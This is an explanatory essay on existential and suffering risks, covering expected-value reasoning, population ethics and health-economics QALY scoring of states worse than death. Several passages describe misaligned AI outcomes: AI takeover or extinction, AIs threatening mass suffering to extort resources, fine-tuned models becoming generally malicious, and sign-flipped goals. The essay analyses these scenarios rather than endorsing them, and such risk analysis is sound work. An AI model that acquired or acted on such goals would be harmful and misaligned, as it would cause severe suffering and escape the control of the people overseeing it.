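# Existential Risks, Suffering Risks and the Expected Value of Risky Technology

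## What is being compared, and in what units

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of an event that would cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts. Philosophers and economists weigh these risks against each other, and against the benefits of the technologies that might cause them, mostly by computing expected values. To do this, they multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Most of the disagreement is about the inputs to this calculation.

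Suppose a government must decide whether to allow a new technology. If all goes well, people now alive and their descendants will live for many centuries in good health. The technology may also kill everyone, or it may lead to a future full of misery. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) treats superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as such a case, though his model covers only success and universal death. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He thinks the comparison others had made to Russian roulette is misleading, because someone who declines to play roulette is safe, whereas about 170,000 people would still die every day in a world without superintelligence.

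Surgery is fairly easy to evaluate because the same patient faces the risk and gets the benefit, and the natural unit is years of that patient's life. The technology is harder to evaluate because many of the people who might enjoy its benefits, or suffer from its failure, do not exist yet. It also isn't obvious how to put everyone dying on the same scale as everyone living in misery. To calculate a single expected value, we have to decide which outcomes to distinguish, whose welfare to add up, and which outcome to score as zero.

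### Extinction and lost potential

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorted risks by their scope (how many people they threaten), their intensity (how badly each person would fare) and their probability. Bostrom called risks existential if they are global in scope and terminal in intensity, meaning that they could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify, since humanity could eventually recover.

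Extinction risk is the part of existential risk in which humanity dies out. Bostrom called sudden extinctions "bangs" and named three other ways of losing humanity's potential. In a "crunch", human life continues but never develops into a far more capable civilisation. In a "shriek", such a civilisation arises, but in a narrow form that realises little of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", it arises and then slowly and irreversibly loses the things we value.

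The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives several reasons not to define existential catastrophe simply as extinction. Humanity will die out eventually, if only through the heat death of the universe, so only premature extinction can be the catastrophe. The end of *Homo sapiens* might not be a catastrophe if intelligent and sentient successors took our place. And some disasters seem about as bad as extinction even though people survive them. Her examples are a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world and keeps most future people at a very low level of welfare, and a nuclear war or pandemic after which the survivors never get beyond subsistence. As a working definition, she counts any event that is nearly as bad as premature extinction, or worse, as an existential catastrophe.

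*Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) objects that Bostrom's definition of existential risk groups vast suffering with extinction, even though extinction is not the worst possible outcome on many value systems. The objection seems right for the purpose of calculation, because an empty planet and a permanently miserable civilisation can both count as existential catastrophes but need different values.

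### Expected value

Write *p* for the probability of an outcome and *v* for its value. The expected value of a choice is the sum of *p* × *v* over all the outcomes it might have. Give the good future a value of 100, extinction 0, the miserable future −100, and life without the technology a certain 60. Let the technology have an 85% chance of success, a 10% chance of causing extinction and a 5% chance of leading to misery. All of these figures are invented. Then:

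- With the technology: 0.85 × 100 + 0.10 × 0 + 0.05 × (−100) = 80
- Without it: 1.00 × 60 = 60

The technology has the higher expected value. But if the miserable future is scored −1,000 instead of −100, the first line becomes 85 + 0 − 50 = 35, and the technology has the lower expected value. The two choices tie at a score of −500. So people who accept the same probabilities can still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how bad one outcome is, even when that outcome has a one-in-twenty chance.

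Nobody can calculate those probabilities from a record of past extinctions. Bostrom's 2002 paper instead uses the best current subjective estimate. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk at the time, because people have to act on what they know when they decide.

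As long as every outcome in a calculation uses the same units, multiplying all the values by 10 or adding 50 to each doesn't change how the choices rank. Adding 50 turns the two results above into 130 and 110, and the gap stays at 20.

Figures from different papers are hard to compare when they use different units. Bostrom (2026) counts an average person's remaining years of life, which he puts at about 40 without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, if medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. He also uses quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which weight each year by how good it is. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) instead measures a future as a share of the best feasible one, defined as a future at the 99.99th centile of the estimator's own probability distribution over value. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025)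 illustrates this scale with an 80% chance that humanity survives this century and an expectation that a surviving future would be 10% as good as it could be. Multiplying these gives 8% of the best feasible value. To add that 8% to Bostrom's 1,400 years, one would first have to specify how many people the best feasible future contains and how well they live.

### Whose welfare goes into the sum

Most of the calculations that reach far into the future rest on total utilitarianism, the view that an outcome is better the greater the sum of welfare in it, with bad lives counting as negative. The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes the scoring simply. Each life gets a number, positive if the life is good, negative if it is bad, and zero if it is neither. The value of a population is the sum of those numbers. Equivalently, as Greaves, in *Population axiology* (2017), writes it, the value is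 the number of people multiplied by their average welfare:

V = N × average welfare

A future can gain value by containing better lives or more good ones, so its size can dominate the result. If every life is bad, adding more lives makes the total worse at the same rate.

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson distinguishes impartiality about when a life takes place, additivity of welfare across lives, and expected value theory as the way to rank risky options. These commitments are usually held together, but one can accept any of them and doubt another. A person might agree that a life in the year 3000 matters as much as one today, and that welfare adds up across lives, and still refuse to base a decision on a very small probability of an enormous total.

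Total utilitarianism is an impersonal view, so it counts both people who already exist and people who will exist only if we act in certain ways. A person-affecting view, as Bostrom (2026) uses the term, counts only the interests of people who already exist. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that on a person-affecting view, sudden extinction would cut an average of about 40 years from the lives of the roughly six billion people then alive, or about 240 billion years of life in total. He put that loss in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease, leaving aside the chance that some of those people might live long enough to benefit from settling space. A total utilitarian counts those lost years and also every worthwhile life that would have followed.

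Philosophers use "person-affecting" for a wider family of views. Greaves distinguishes presentism (only people who exist now matter), actualism (everyone who ever actually exists matters) and necessitarianism (only people who will exist whatever we choose matter). She finds few if any serious defenders of presentism, the view closest to a calculation that counts only people now alive.

The broader versions of such calculations may give similar answers in practice, so this objection may be weaker than it sounds. Bostrom's 2003 formulation included people who will come to exist. He then pointed out that almost any action with a large effect on the future also changes which sperm meets which egg, so different choices lead to different sets of people. Few, if any, future people would then exist under every option and fare better under one than another. A calculation that counts only people who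 meet both conditions therefore counts mostly those already alive.

### Extinction as the zero point

Most calculations in this field score extinction as 0. Forethought stipulates that the total extinction of Earth-originating life is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. Scoring extinction as 0 is natural for a total utilitarian, because a world with no lives has no welfare to add up. Greaves sets much the same benchmark by defining the value of humanity's future as whatever would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. The extinction has to be painless to score 0, because extinction by slow famine, for example, would involve suffering and score below 0. That suffering is small compared with trillions of future lives, but it may not be small in a sum limited to people now alive.

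The value of zero also applies only to the end of *all* Earth-originating life. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that another species on Earth would develop a civilisation if humans alone died out, and gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle our part of the cosmos if no intelligent life from Earth did. If either would happen, human extinction wouldn't leave the universe empty, and its value would depend on how that species or those aliens lived.

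Extinction scores 0, and a future worse than extinction scores below 0, which is easy to forget when a scale runs from 0 to 1. MacAskill groups extinction with takeover by misaligned AI (AI whose aims conflict with ours) as "roughly zero-value futures", and treats futures that are bad on balance as a separate concern. Forethought is more careful about takeover. It notes that on many views such a future is very unlikely to be worth exactly nothing, and that it could be very negative if the AI spread through space and displaced aliens who would have used the resources well. In the invented example above, rounding the miserable future up to 0, on the grounds that it is an existential catastrophe like extinction, raises the technology's expected value from 80 to 85. If that future should score −1,000, the same rounding raises the expected value from 35 to 85 and hides the reason for refusing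 the technology.

Setting the value of extinction at 0 also allows a common shortcut, in which the expected value of the future is the probability of survival multiplied by the value of the future given survival. Survival is then worth promoting only if the value given survival is positive. MacAskill's example uses an 80% chance of survival and a value of 10% given survival. If that value were −10% instead, the expected value would be −8%, and raising the chance of survival to 90% would lower it to −9%. Forethought explicitly assumes that the value given survival is positive.

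These calculations have a second zero, the level at which a life is neither good nor bad, and moving it can change the results more. Greaves notes that total utilitarianism is well-defined only relative to such a point, which people usually place where a life becomes "worth living". Shifting it changes every life's score by the same amount, so it changes a future's total by that amount times the number of lives, which differs between futures. Imagine 100 billion people at a welfare level of 3 each. Their future scores +300 billion and is better than extinction. Now suppose we had put the zero 5 points too low. The same lives are really at −2 each, the total is −200 billion, and extinction is better.

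Bostrom noted in 2002 that his definition of existential risk, in the category he called "bangs", implicitly assumes that being alive is no worse than never existing. Schopenhauer held that never existing is better, as did Silenus in Greek myth. If they were right, it would not be an existential disaster for humanity to choose to die out. The assumption is still disputed. Greaves observes that total utilitarianism quite naturally implies that early extinction would be very bad, but that this is less clear on person-affecting views or views that give strong priority to reducing suffering. Some people also think humanity harms other animals so much that its early end would be an improvement even by total utilitarian standards.

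### The same three outcomes under two views

Now that the zero is fixed, one table can compare the three outcomes of the opening choice. A year of good life counts as +1 and a year of misery as −1. We assume that 8 billion people are alive now and that 100 billion will live later unless humanity dies out. In the good future, each person, now or later, lives 1,400 good years. In the miserable future, people alive now live out an ordinary 40 good years, and each later person lives 80 years of misery. The 40 and the 1,400 come from Bostrom's 2026 paper, and the other numbers are illustrative.

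| Outcome | Only people now alive count | All people, now and future, count |
|---|---|---|
| Long, good lives | +11.2 trillion (best) | +151.2 trillion (best) |
| Extinction now | 0 (worst) | 0 (middle) |
| Misery for later generations | +0.32 trillion (middle) | −7.68 trillion (worst) |

Both views rank the good future best, but they disagree about which outcome is worst. For people now alive, extinction is worst, because they would each lose 40 years of life, while the misery would begin only after they had died. The misery is worse than extinction when later people are counted too.

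Whether the two rankings disagree depends on when the misery begins and how many later people endure it. If it began tomorrow and people now alive endured 40 years of it, the total in their column would be −0.32 trillion and the rankings would agree. If there were fewer than 4 billion later people instead of 100 billion, their suffering would no longer outweigh the 40 good years before it, and extinction would rank last in the right-hand column too.

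The left-hand column would still read +0.32 trillion if the later generations were blissful instead of miserable, which is a worse problem than its low count. Greaves uses a case of this kind against presentism. She compares two futures with equal numbers of people, none of them alive yet, one blissful and one hellish. A presentist must call them equally good, which she finds obviously absurd, and it is hard to disagree. Bostrom, however, presents the person-affecting calculation as one perspective among several, not as a full evaluation, and leaves the impersonal analysis for future work. His figures can show what risk would be worth running for existing people's own sake, but they exclude any risk of suffering after those people have died.

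## What counts as a suffering risk

The miserable future in that table, with its 100 billion people, may be too small to be a suffering risk as researchers usually understand the term. According to DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, people kill about 70 billion land animals for meat each year. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, does not count even factory farming as an s-risk, because an s-risk would have to involve several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists today.

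### How much suffering is enough

The idea of suffering risks came before any threshold for what counts as one. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) listed ways settling space might multiply suffering. People might spread wild animals to other planets, or run simulations so detailed that the simulated creatures feel pain. Advanced AI might rely on vast numbers of small programs that suffer as they work. Tomasik also allowed for developments that nobody has imagined yet.

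Althaus and Gloor, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2016 paper, credit Tomasik with essentially coining the term. The definition given at the start is theirs, and it requires "cosmically significant" amounts of suffering. By "significant" they mean significant relative to expected future suffering, and they count only "action-relevant" suffering, roughly the suffering our choices could affect. Without that restriction, if distant galaxies we can never reach were full of misery, any suffering we could influence would be tiny by comparison, and nothing would qualify as an s-risk.

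Other researchers compare the suffering with the past instead. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), a talk by Max Daniel, defines suffering risks as risks of severe suffering that is spread across the cosmos and far exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. The philosopher Simon Knutsson's *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering* (2025) uses almost the same definition, taken from a book Baumann wrote after Daniel's talk.

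These two tests can disagree. Let one unit be all the suffering there has ever been on Earth, and take two invented cases:

- There is a 1% chance of a future with a trillion units of suffering, and otherwise there will be almost none. Expected future suffering is 10 billion units. An event that adds 1,000 units is a thousand times worse than all of Earth's history, but it is only one ten-millionth of the expectation. It passes Daniel's test and fails the relative one.
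- Humanity is sure to stay on Earth and will nearly abolish suffering, so that we expect only 0.01 units. An event that adds half a unit is 50 times the expectation, but smaller than the past. It fails Daniel's test. It passes the relative one, though few people would call it cosmic.

The relative test is awkward because two people with different forecasts will classify the same event differently. An event could stop being an s-risk because somebody had thought of a much worse one. Daniel's test is more stable, but it depends on how much suffering there has been on Earth, which nobody has measured and which depends heavily on whether insects can suffer. Most scenarios in this literature involve so much suffering that they would probably pass both tests. Daniel's test seems better for defining the term, and the relative test seems better for deciding what to work on.

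### Scope and severity

Daniel places s-risks on Bostrom's grid of scope and severity. A fatal car crash is very bad for one person. Being tortured for the rest of one's life is arguably worse, but it also affects one person. Human extinction affects all future generations and removes everything valuable. S-risks exceed extinction in both scope and severity, since they threaten sentient life throughout the universe and create a great deal that is bad as well as removing what is good.

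Daniel's talk opens with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which an operator wants a woman's uploaded mind to serve as a virtual butler. When she refuses, he speeds up time for her, so she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Treating an astronomical number of uploaded minds this way would be an s-risk, but the story's case is not, because it has only one victim.

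Daniel says he defines s-risks to have the largest possible scope and severity, but then describes them as roughly as severe as factory farming. The second description is looser, because factory farming is terrible but not the worst treatment imaginable. Later usage follows the looser description. Knutsson begins with a world of almost nothing but torment, then considers less extreme versions in which fewer beings suffer or they suffer less severely, and he still counts these as s-risks. He also counts mixed futures with many fortunate lives, provided they contain vast amounts of severe suffering.

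This last point matters for expected value. A future classed as an s-risk contains at least a certain amount of suffering, but its total score could still be above or below zero.

### Suffering risks that are not existential risks

Althaus and Gloor give an example of such a mixed future. An event creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. Score each happy life as +1 and each unhappy life as −1. The total is then:

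10³⁵ − 10²⁵ = 0.9999999999 × 10³⁵

The event has reduced the value of the future by one part in ten billion, which is too small to be the drastic loss of potential that an existential risk requires. Althaus and Gloor allow that it is an existential risk in a rather weak sense, because the future would have been even better (by two parts in ten billion, on the scores above) if the unhappy beings had been happy. Yet there are more than a quadrillion times as many unhappy beings as there are people alive today.

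The example assumes that an unhappy life is exactly as bad as a happy life is good. Someone who thought one unhappy life outweighed ten billion happy ones would score the whole future at about zero and say the event had destroyed all of its value.

The other assumption the example needs is that the rest of the future is almost free of suffering. Suppose we were confident of getting this future, but one in every 100,000 of its inhabitants was going to be miserable regardless. It would then contain 10³⁰ unhappy beings before the event, and the extra 10²⁵ would increase that number by only a hundred-thousandth. By Althaus and Gloor's relative test, that would hardly be significant.

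The following cases show how the two categories overlap. The first four are adapted from ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish's *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, whose examples all involve misaligned AI.

| Outcome | Existential risk? | Suffering risk? |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills all humans, and no great suffering follows | Yes | No |
| AI keeps humans as pets, limiting their growth without causing immense suffering | Yes | No |
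| AI kills all humans and simulates many suffering alien civilisations | Yes | Yes |
| AI fills the universe with severe suffering | Yes | Yes |
| 10²⁵ unhappy beings join 10³⁵ happy ones | Only in a weak sense | Yes, if little other suffering is expected |
| A quarter of the universe is full of suffering and the rest is full of happiness | Depends on whether the happiness outweighs the suffering | Yes |
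| Factory farming continues at its present scale | No | No |

The divided universe is Daniel's example. He introduces s-risks as a subclass of existential risks, but he makes an exception for people who think humanity could reach its full potential in such a universe. In their view, the suffering in one quarter would be worth accepting, so the outcome would involve no loss of potential.

### Fates worse than extinction

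Some writers use "hyperexistential risk" for a related idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who researches AI alignment (the problem of giving AI the goals its designers intend), applies the term to any artificial general intelligence whose outcome would be worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. *Hellish existential catastrophe*, by Pablo, Gertler and Leo, has a stricter definition, under which the catastrophe must both destroy humanity's long-term potential and create negative value on an astronomical scale.

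Both versions concern the net value of an outcome, whereas an s-risk concerns the amount of suffering in it. ignoranceprior and colleagues suggest that all s-risks are arguably hyperexistential, since a universe full of severe suffering would probably be worse than death. That seems true of such a universe but not of the mixed futures. If happy and unhappy lives are weighted equally, the future with 10³⁵ happy beings is far better than extinction, even after the event.

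It also seems possible for a risk to be hyperexistential without being an s-risk. The future with 100 billion miserable people scored −7.68 trillion, below extinction, so an AI that caused it would meet Yudkowsky's definition even if the suffering was too small to count as cosmic. A future might also be worse than extinction for reasons other than suffering. For example, someone who thinks slavery is bad in itself could consider a galaxy of contented slaves worse than extinction.

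For an expected value calculation, "hyperexistential" is the more informative label, because it tells us that the outcome scores below zero.

### Whether the definition settles the priority

One complaint about the relative definition is that it makes s-risks important by stipulation. If an s-risk must be large compared with all the suffering we could affect, then people who mainly want to reduce suffering seem bound to put s-risks first, whatever the world is like. It is as if doctors defined a "major disease" as one that causes a large share of all deaths, and then argued that major diseases deserve the most funding.

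Daniel answers a similar worry about his own definition. S-risks are the worst risks in scope and severity because he defined them that way, but he doesn't conclude that preventing them is the best thing to do, because he rejects the premise that the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks. A sensible choice also depends on how probable the risks are, how much anyone can do about them and how many people are already trying. Working on s-risks would make no sense if their probability were zero or if nothing could reduce them.

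How well this reply applies to the relative definition depends on what we compare with expected future suffering. For example, an event might have a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a million units of suffering, while everything else in the future adds up to an expected 10 units. If we compare the suffering the event would cause, it is 100,000 times the expected amount and clearly significant. If we first multiply it by the event's probability, it comes to a thousandth of a unit, or one ten-thousandth of the total, and is not significant.

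On the first reading, an s-risk may be far too improbable to deserve attention, and Daniel's reply works. On the second, the definition already includes probability, so the only open question is how likely we are to be able to do something about the risk. Althaus and Gloor write of events that bring about suffering in significant amounts, which fits the first reading better.

Organisations that give s-risks priority offer further arguments. On its *About us* page, the Center for Reducing Suffering appeals to how likely s-risks seem and how few people work on them, as well as to their scale and severity. Even people who work on s-risks disagree about how likely they are. Sotala and Gloor's *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) argues that s-risks are about as probable as extinction, while DiGiovanni thinks the worst of them are much less likely.

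In its 2026 discussion of whether people who want to reduce suffering should focus on AI, the Center for Reducing Suffering recommends taking AI seriously without letting it dominate everything else. It cites deep uncertainty about whether, when and how AI will affect suffering in the long run. This is more cautious than one might expect from a group whose main priority is s-risks, and it shows how much the definition of an s-risk leaves undecided.

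### Side effects, cruelty and nature

Baumann sorts s-risks by their causes. An incidental s-risk is a side effect of something an agent does for another purpose. An agential s-risk comes from an agent who intends harm, and a natural s-risk involves no powerful agent.

Simulation is an example of an incidental cause. DiGiovanni imagines a civilisation that wants to predict what other intelligent life it might meet. It could simulate evolution on many kinds of planets, and more detailed simulations would give better predictions. With enough detail, the simulated animals might feel hunger and pain. Removing their suffering would take effort or make the simulation less faithful, so a civilisation that didn't care about them would leave it in. It might run the simulation an enormous number of times.

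Useful artificial minds might suffer for a similar reason. Animals evolved to learn from pain what to avoid, and Baumann suggests that artificial learners might also work more efficiently with negative signals. Daniel adds that the first sentient programs might be unable to communicate, in which case we could make them suffer without noticing.

These arguments depend on digital minds being able to suffer, which philosophers dispute. They also depend on it being hard to design minds that do the same work without suffering. DiGiovanni thinks that if this were very easy, an s-risk from digital labour would be unlikely by default, since even a little concern would be enough to prevent it. Baumann points out that some agents might prefer a painless alternative but be unwilling to give up resources for it.

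Threats are an agential cause. Suppose one AI wants resources from another that cares about preventing suffering. The first can threaten to create suffering on a huge scale unless it gets them. If the second refuses, the first may carry out the threat, although neither wanted the suffering for its own sake and both end up worse off. DiGiovanni thinks greater intelligence alone would not prevent this, because the known causes of conflict between rational human opponents would also apply to rational AIs. The Center on Long-Term Risk is working on "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to bargaining strategies that leave every party better off whatever strategies they started with.

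An agent might also be cruel. Baumann's examples are sadism, hatred of another group and a desire for revenge. In 2017, Daniel thought people were very unlikely to build an AI whose ultimate goal was to create suffering, and he considered evil intent a tiny part of the problem.

The Center on Long-Term Risk now puts much more weight on malice. In its *Model Persona Research Agenda*, it describes itself as primarily concerned with the deliberate creation of suffering. Its earlier experimental agenda concentrated on conflict, and the new one adds spite, sadism and punitiveness as traits that AI might acquire for other reasons.

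Part of the reason is a series of experiments on what researchers call emergent misalignment. Developers often train a finished language model further on a narrow set of examples. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes how models trained on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour often become malicious more generally. In one of its case studies, this happened even though the training examples contained no bad behaviour.

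These results suggest that Daniel's view of intent is too relaxed, since a model can evidently acquire malicious traits that nobody meant to give it. But nothing in them comes close to an AI creating suffering on a cosmic scale, and the Center says no specific path to catastrophe seems particularly likely.

Natural s-risks would involve suffering like that of wild animals on Earth, which endure hunger, disease and predation. DiGiovanni notes that the Milky Way may have billions of planets capable of supporting life. If animals like ours had evolved on many of them, there would be suffering on an astronomical scale that nobody had caused. This may already be happening, so it is a little odd to call it a risk. Baumann answers that the risk is that we will fail to relieve the suffering when we could. He considers natural s-risks less worrying than other kinds, because nobody has observed alien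 life and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of such suffering.

Baumann classes wild animal suffering on other planets as incidental if humans spread the animals there, because people would have caused it. Humans might make a planet habitable, or send capsules of simple life to distant stars and let evolution begin again. On average, each planet would then repeat the suffering of Earth's evolutionary history. Tomasik thinks digital minds could be a larger problem. Life on a planet's surface captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and a civilisation that harnessed more of it could run far more minds. Making a planet habitable would also take at least thousands of years, and he expects human-level digital intelligence to arrive well before that.

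*The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (jonleighton and david-veldran, 2026) offers a newer classification that covers only AI. It distinguishes human misuse of AI, uncontrolled AI with the wrong goals, and uncontrolled AI that faithfully follows our own flawed values. An AI of the third kind might expand factory farming because its designers saw nothing wrong with the practice. This is a useful addition to Baumann's scheme, which would class that case as incidental. But the classification also includes unemployment and workplace surveillance, which are much too small to be s-risks on any of the definitions above.

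### Near misses

The "near miss" argument is that an AI with almost the right goals could be worse than one whose goals have nothing to do with ours.

According to DiGiovanni, most goals an AI could have do not involve suffering. An AI designed only to make paperclips might kill everyone, but causing suffering would not be its aim. If designers almost succeed in giving an AI our values, however, suffering will play a large part in its decisions, and a small mistake could make it increase suffering instead of reducing it. Yudkowsky makes the point using a function V that perfectly describes what we value. An AI that maximises V is very close in design to one that maximises −V, which would bring about the worst outcomes we can conceive of.

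Something like this happened on a small scale when OpenAI tried to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, and a bug made the model produce as much of that text as it could. A less extreme near miss would be an AI that tries to fill the universe with happy minds but misunderstands happiness and creates minds that suffer.

Even an unlikely reversal might matter. Let M be the greatest amount of suffering that an AI could create, and suppose that an AI indifferent to suffering would create a millionth of M. Teaching the AI to care about suffering can then prevent at most M/1,000,000. If, with probability *q*, a mistake reverses the lesson and the AI creates M instead, the expected harm is *q* × M. Teaching it to care therefore increases expected suffering whenever *q* is greater than one in a million.

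The result depends heavily on how bad the indifferent AI would be. If it created a tenth of M instead of a millionth, *q* would have to exceed 10%. Tomasik gives reasons to think that such an AI would cause harm. To make its paperclips, it would have reason to do science, perhaps by experimenting on sentient creatures, and it would need large numbers of possibly sentient robots. He expects some such AIs to cause much more suffering than an AI with humane values, and others less. A slightly mistaken AI might retain enough of our values to avoid the worst agonies.

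Designers could also guard against a reversed sign by testing for it, or by having teams specify the goal independently. So the argument seems strong if a complete reversal remains a real possibility after such checks, and much weaker for ordinary mistakes.

The possibility of near misses complicates the case for alignment research. Near misses would hardly ever happen without such research, because AI would have goals unrelated to ours, and they would not happen if the research succeeded perfectly. The danger is greatest somewhere in between, and it isn't clear whether more research would now move us towards that point or away from it. For this and other reasons, DiGiovanni doubts that alignment work reliably reduces s-risks, although it may reduce some of them.

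Yudkowsky proposes keeping an AI's design far from any design that would produce a fate worse than death. One way would be to leave a full description of human values out of early systems and have people label death and everything worse simply as "bad". If the sign of the AI's goal were reversed, the AI would then have no description of the worst outcomes to aim for. But an AI with only that label would also have no reason to prefer quick extinction to endless misery if it had to choose between them.

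## How health economics scores lives, including states worse than death

Health economists routinely measure how much worse than death some conditions are. Health services need those numbers to choose between treatments that prolong life and those that relieve suffering. The unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which Bostrom also uses in his analysis of superintelligence. A year in full health is one QALY, and so are two years in a state with a quality weight of 0.5.

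### From a questionnaire to a QALY

The weights often come from EQ-5D, a questionnaire developed by the EuroQol Group that asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. According to ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026), the current version offers five answers to each question, from no problems (1) to extreme problems (5). A patient's answers form one of 3,125 (5⁵) five-digit profiles, from 11111 (full health) to 55555 (the worst state the questionnaire can describe).

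A "value set" converts each profile into a weight by starting from 1 and subtracting an amount for each problem. Researchers estimate those amounts by asking members of the public to choose between imaginary lives. In a time trade-off, people choose between ten years in a poor state of health and a shorter life in full health. If someone finds ten years in the state and eight years in full health equally attractive, the state's weight is 8/10 = 0.8.

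The standard gamble uses risk instead of time. People choose between living in the state for certain and taking a treatment that either restores full health or kills them. Someone who would take the treatment only if it had at least an 80% chance of success gives the state a weight of 0.8, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. According to *Drop Dead* (Sampson, Parkin and Devlin, 2020), researchers developed the time trade-off in 1972 because people found the standard gamble's probabilities hard to understand.

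The EQ-5D-5L describes 3,125 health states, too many for one person to value in an interview. For the newest UK value set, reported in *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults, who each valued ten states. The interviews covered 102 states in total, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate values for the rest.

Take a patient with the profile 32343, who has severe pain, slight problems with self-care and moderate problems with everything else. Suppose the value set subtracts 0.06 for mobility, 0.04 for self-care, 0.07 for usual activities, 0.22 for pain and 0.11 for anxiety (all invented amounts). The weight is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. A new drug would improve the profile to 21222, with a weight of 0.80, and extend the patient's life from four years to six:

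- Without the drug: 4 × 0.50 = 2.0 QALYs
- With the drug: 6 × 0.80 = 4.8 QALYs

The drug provides 2.8 QALYs, 1.2 from improving the first four years and 1.6 from adding two more. The weights are realistic. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) applied the new UK value set to a national survey and found an average weight of 0.501 among people who called their health bad and 0.811 among those who called it fair.

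If the drug costs £84,000 more than existing care, each QALY costs £30,000. (This leaves out discounting, which makes later years count for less.) The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the health service in England, has used a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY since April 2026, so the drug would be borderline. Committees multiply the QALY gain by 1.2 or 1.7 for severe conditions (NICE, *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update*, 2026). Multiplying by 1.2 would reduce this drug's cost to £25,000 per QALY.

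### Asking about states worse than death

The ordinary time trade-off can't produce a negative weight, since, as *Time trade-off* notes, nobody can live a negative number of years. The researchers behind the first UK value set, in the 1990s, therefore gave people a separate task for any state they considered worse than death. The choice was between dying at once and living for ten years, first in the bad state and then in full health. *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States*, a study that used the same task, gives the formula. Let *x* be the number of healthy years that makes the two options equally attractive, and *v* the weight of the state. Death scores 0, so:

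(10 − x) × v + x × 1 = 0, which gives v = −x / (10 − x)

Someone who needs five healthy years to make up for five years in the state gives it a weight of −1, and someone who needs eight healthy years to make up for two gives it −4. Interviewers worked in steps of three months, so the most extreme possible answer was nine years and nine months of health to make up for three months in the state, which gives a weight of −9.75/0.25 = −39.

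A few answers like that can dominate an average. Suppose 95 of 100 people give a state +0.5 and the other five give it −39. The mean is −1.475, although 95% think the state is better than death. *Time to tweak the TTO* also points out that giving up one more year changes the weight more below zero than above it. Going from eight healthy years to nine lowers the weight from −4 to −9, whereas a year in the ordinary task always counts for 0.1.

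Researchers dealt with both problems by rescaling the negative answers:

v′ = v / (1 − v)

This turns −39 into −0.975 and −4 into −0.8. In general, it turns an answer of *x* healthy years into a weight of −*x*/10, so each year again changes the weight by 0.1. But the new weights contradict the answers they are based on. The person who needed eight healthy years to make up for two bad ones judged the whole ten years exactly as good as being dead, so those ten years should score 0 QALYs. With a weight of −0.8, they score 2 × (−0.8) + 8 = 6.4 QALYs.

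Newer studies avoid the rescaling by asking a different question. Someone who thinks a state is worse than death now compares ten healthy years followed by ten years in the state with a shorter life of *y* healthy years. *Estimating an EQ-5D-3L Value Set for Romania Using Time Trade-Off* gives the resulting weight, which follows from 10 + 10v = y:

v = (y − 10) / 10

If the two lives are equally attractive when *y* is 6, the weight is −0.4. The lowest possible weight is −1, for someone who would give up all ten healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones. With twenty healthy years to give up, it would be −2. Researchers had also tried adding healthy years to the task for every state. According to *Introducing the composite time trade-off*, people struggled with this and gave inconsistent answers, so the current method keeps the ordinary task for states better than death.

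A respondent who answers −1 may therefore consider the state much worse than that. Sampson and colleagues note that an English study published in 2018 treated −1 as meaning "−1 or worse". They consider both this and the older rescaling arbitrary judgements, and point out that the two contradict each other on whether the scale should extend equally far above and below zero.

### The lowest weights in use

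In the value set by Rowen and colleagues, the worst state, 55555, scores −0.567, close to the minimum of −0.594 in the 1990s set. NICE has used the new set since 27 August 2026. The 2018 value set for England, from *Valuing health-related quality of life*, had a much higher minimum, but NICE never adopted it because reviewers had doubts about the data and the modelling.

The weights for other countries in the table below come from studies that used or compared those countries' value sets. The American figures are from *EQ-5D-5L measurement properties are superior to EQ-5D-3L across the continuum of health*, and the Danish and Hungarian ones are from *A head-to-head comparison of the EQ-5D-5L and 15D descriptive systems*. *Predicting EQ-5D-5L crosswalk from the PROMIS-29 profile* gives the French and German figures for the older questionnaire, which has three answers per question instead of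 five. The German figure for the newer questionnaire is from a study of lymphoma patients, *Tisagenlecleucel yields superior patient-reported health-related quality of life*.

| Value set | Answers per question | Lowest weight |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | −0.109 |
| Germany | 3 | −0.205 |
| England (2018) | 5 | −0.285 |
| France | 3 | −0.530 |
| United Kingdom (2026) | 5 | −0.567 |
| United States | 5 | −0.573 |
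| United Kingdom (1990s) | 3 | −0.594 |
| Germany | 5 | −0.661 |
| Denmark | 5 | −0.758 |
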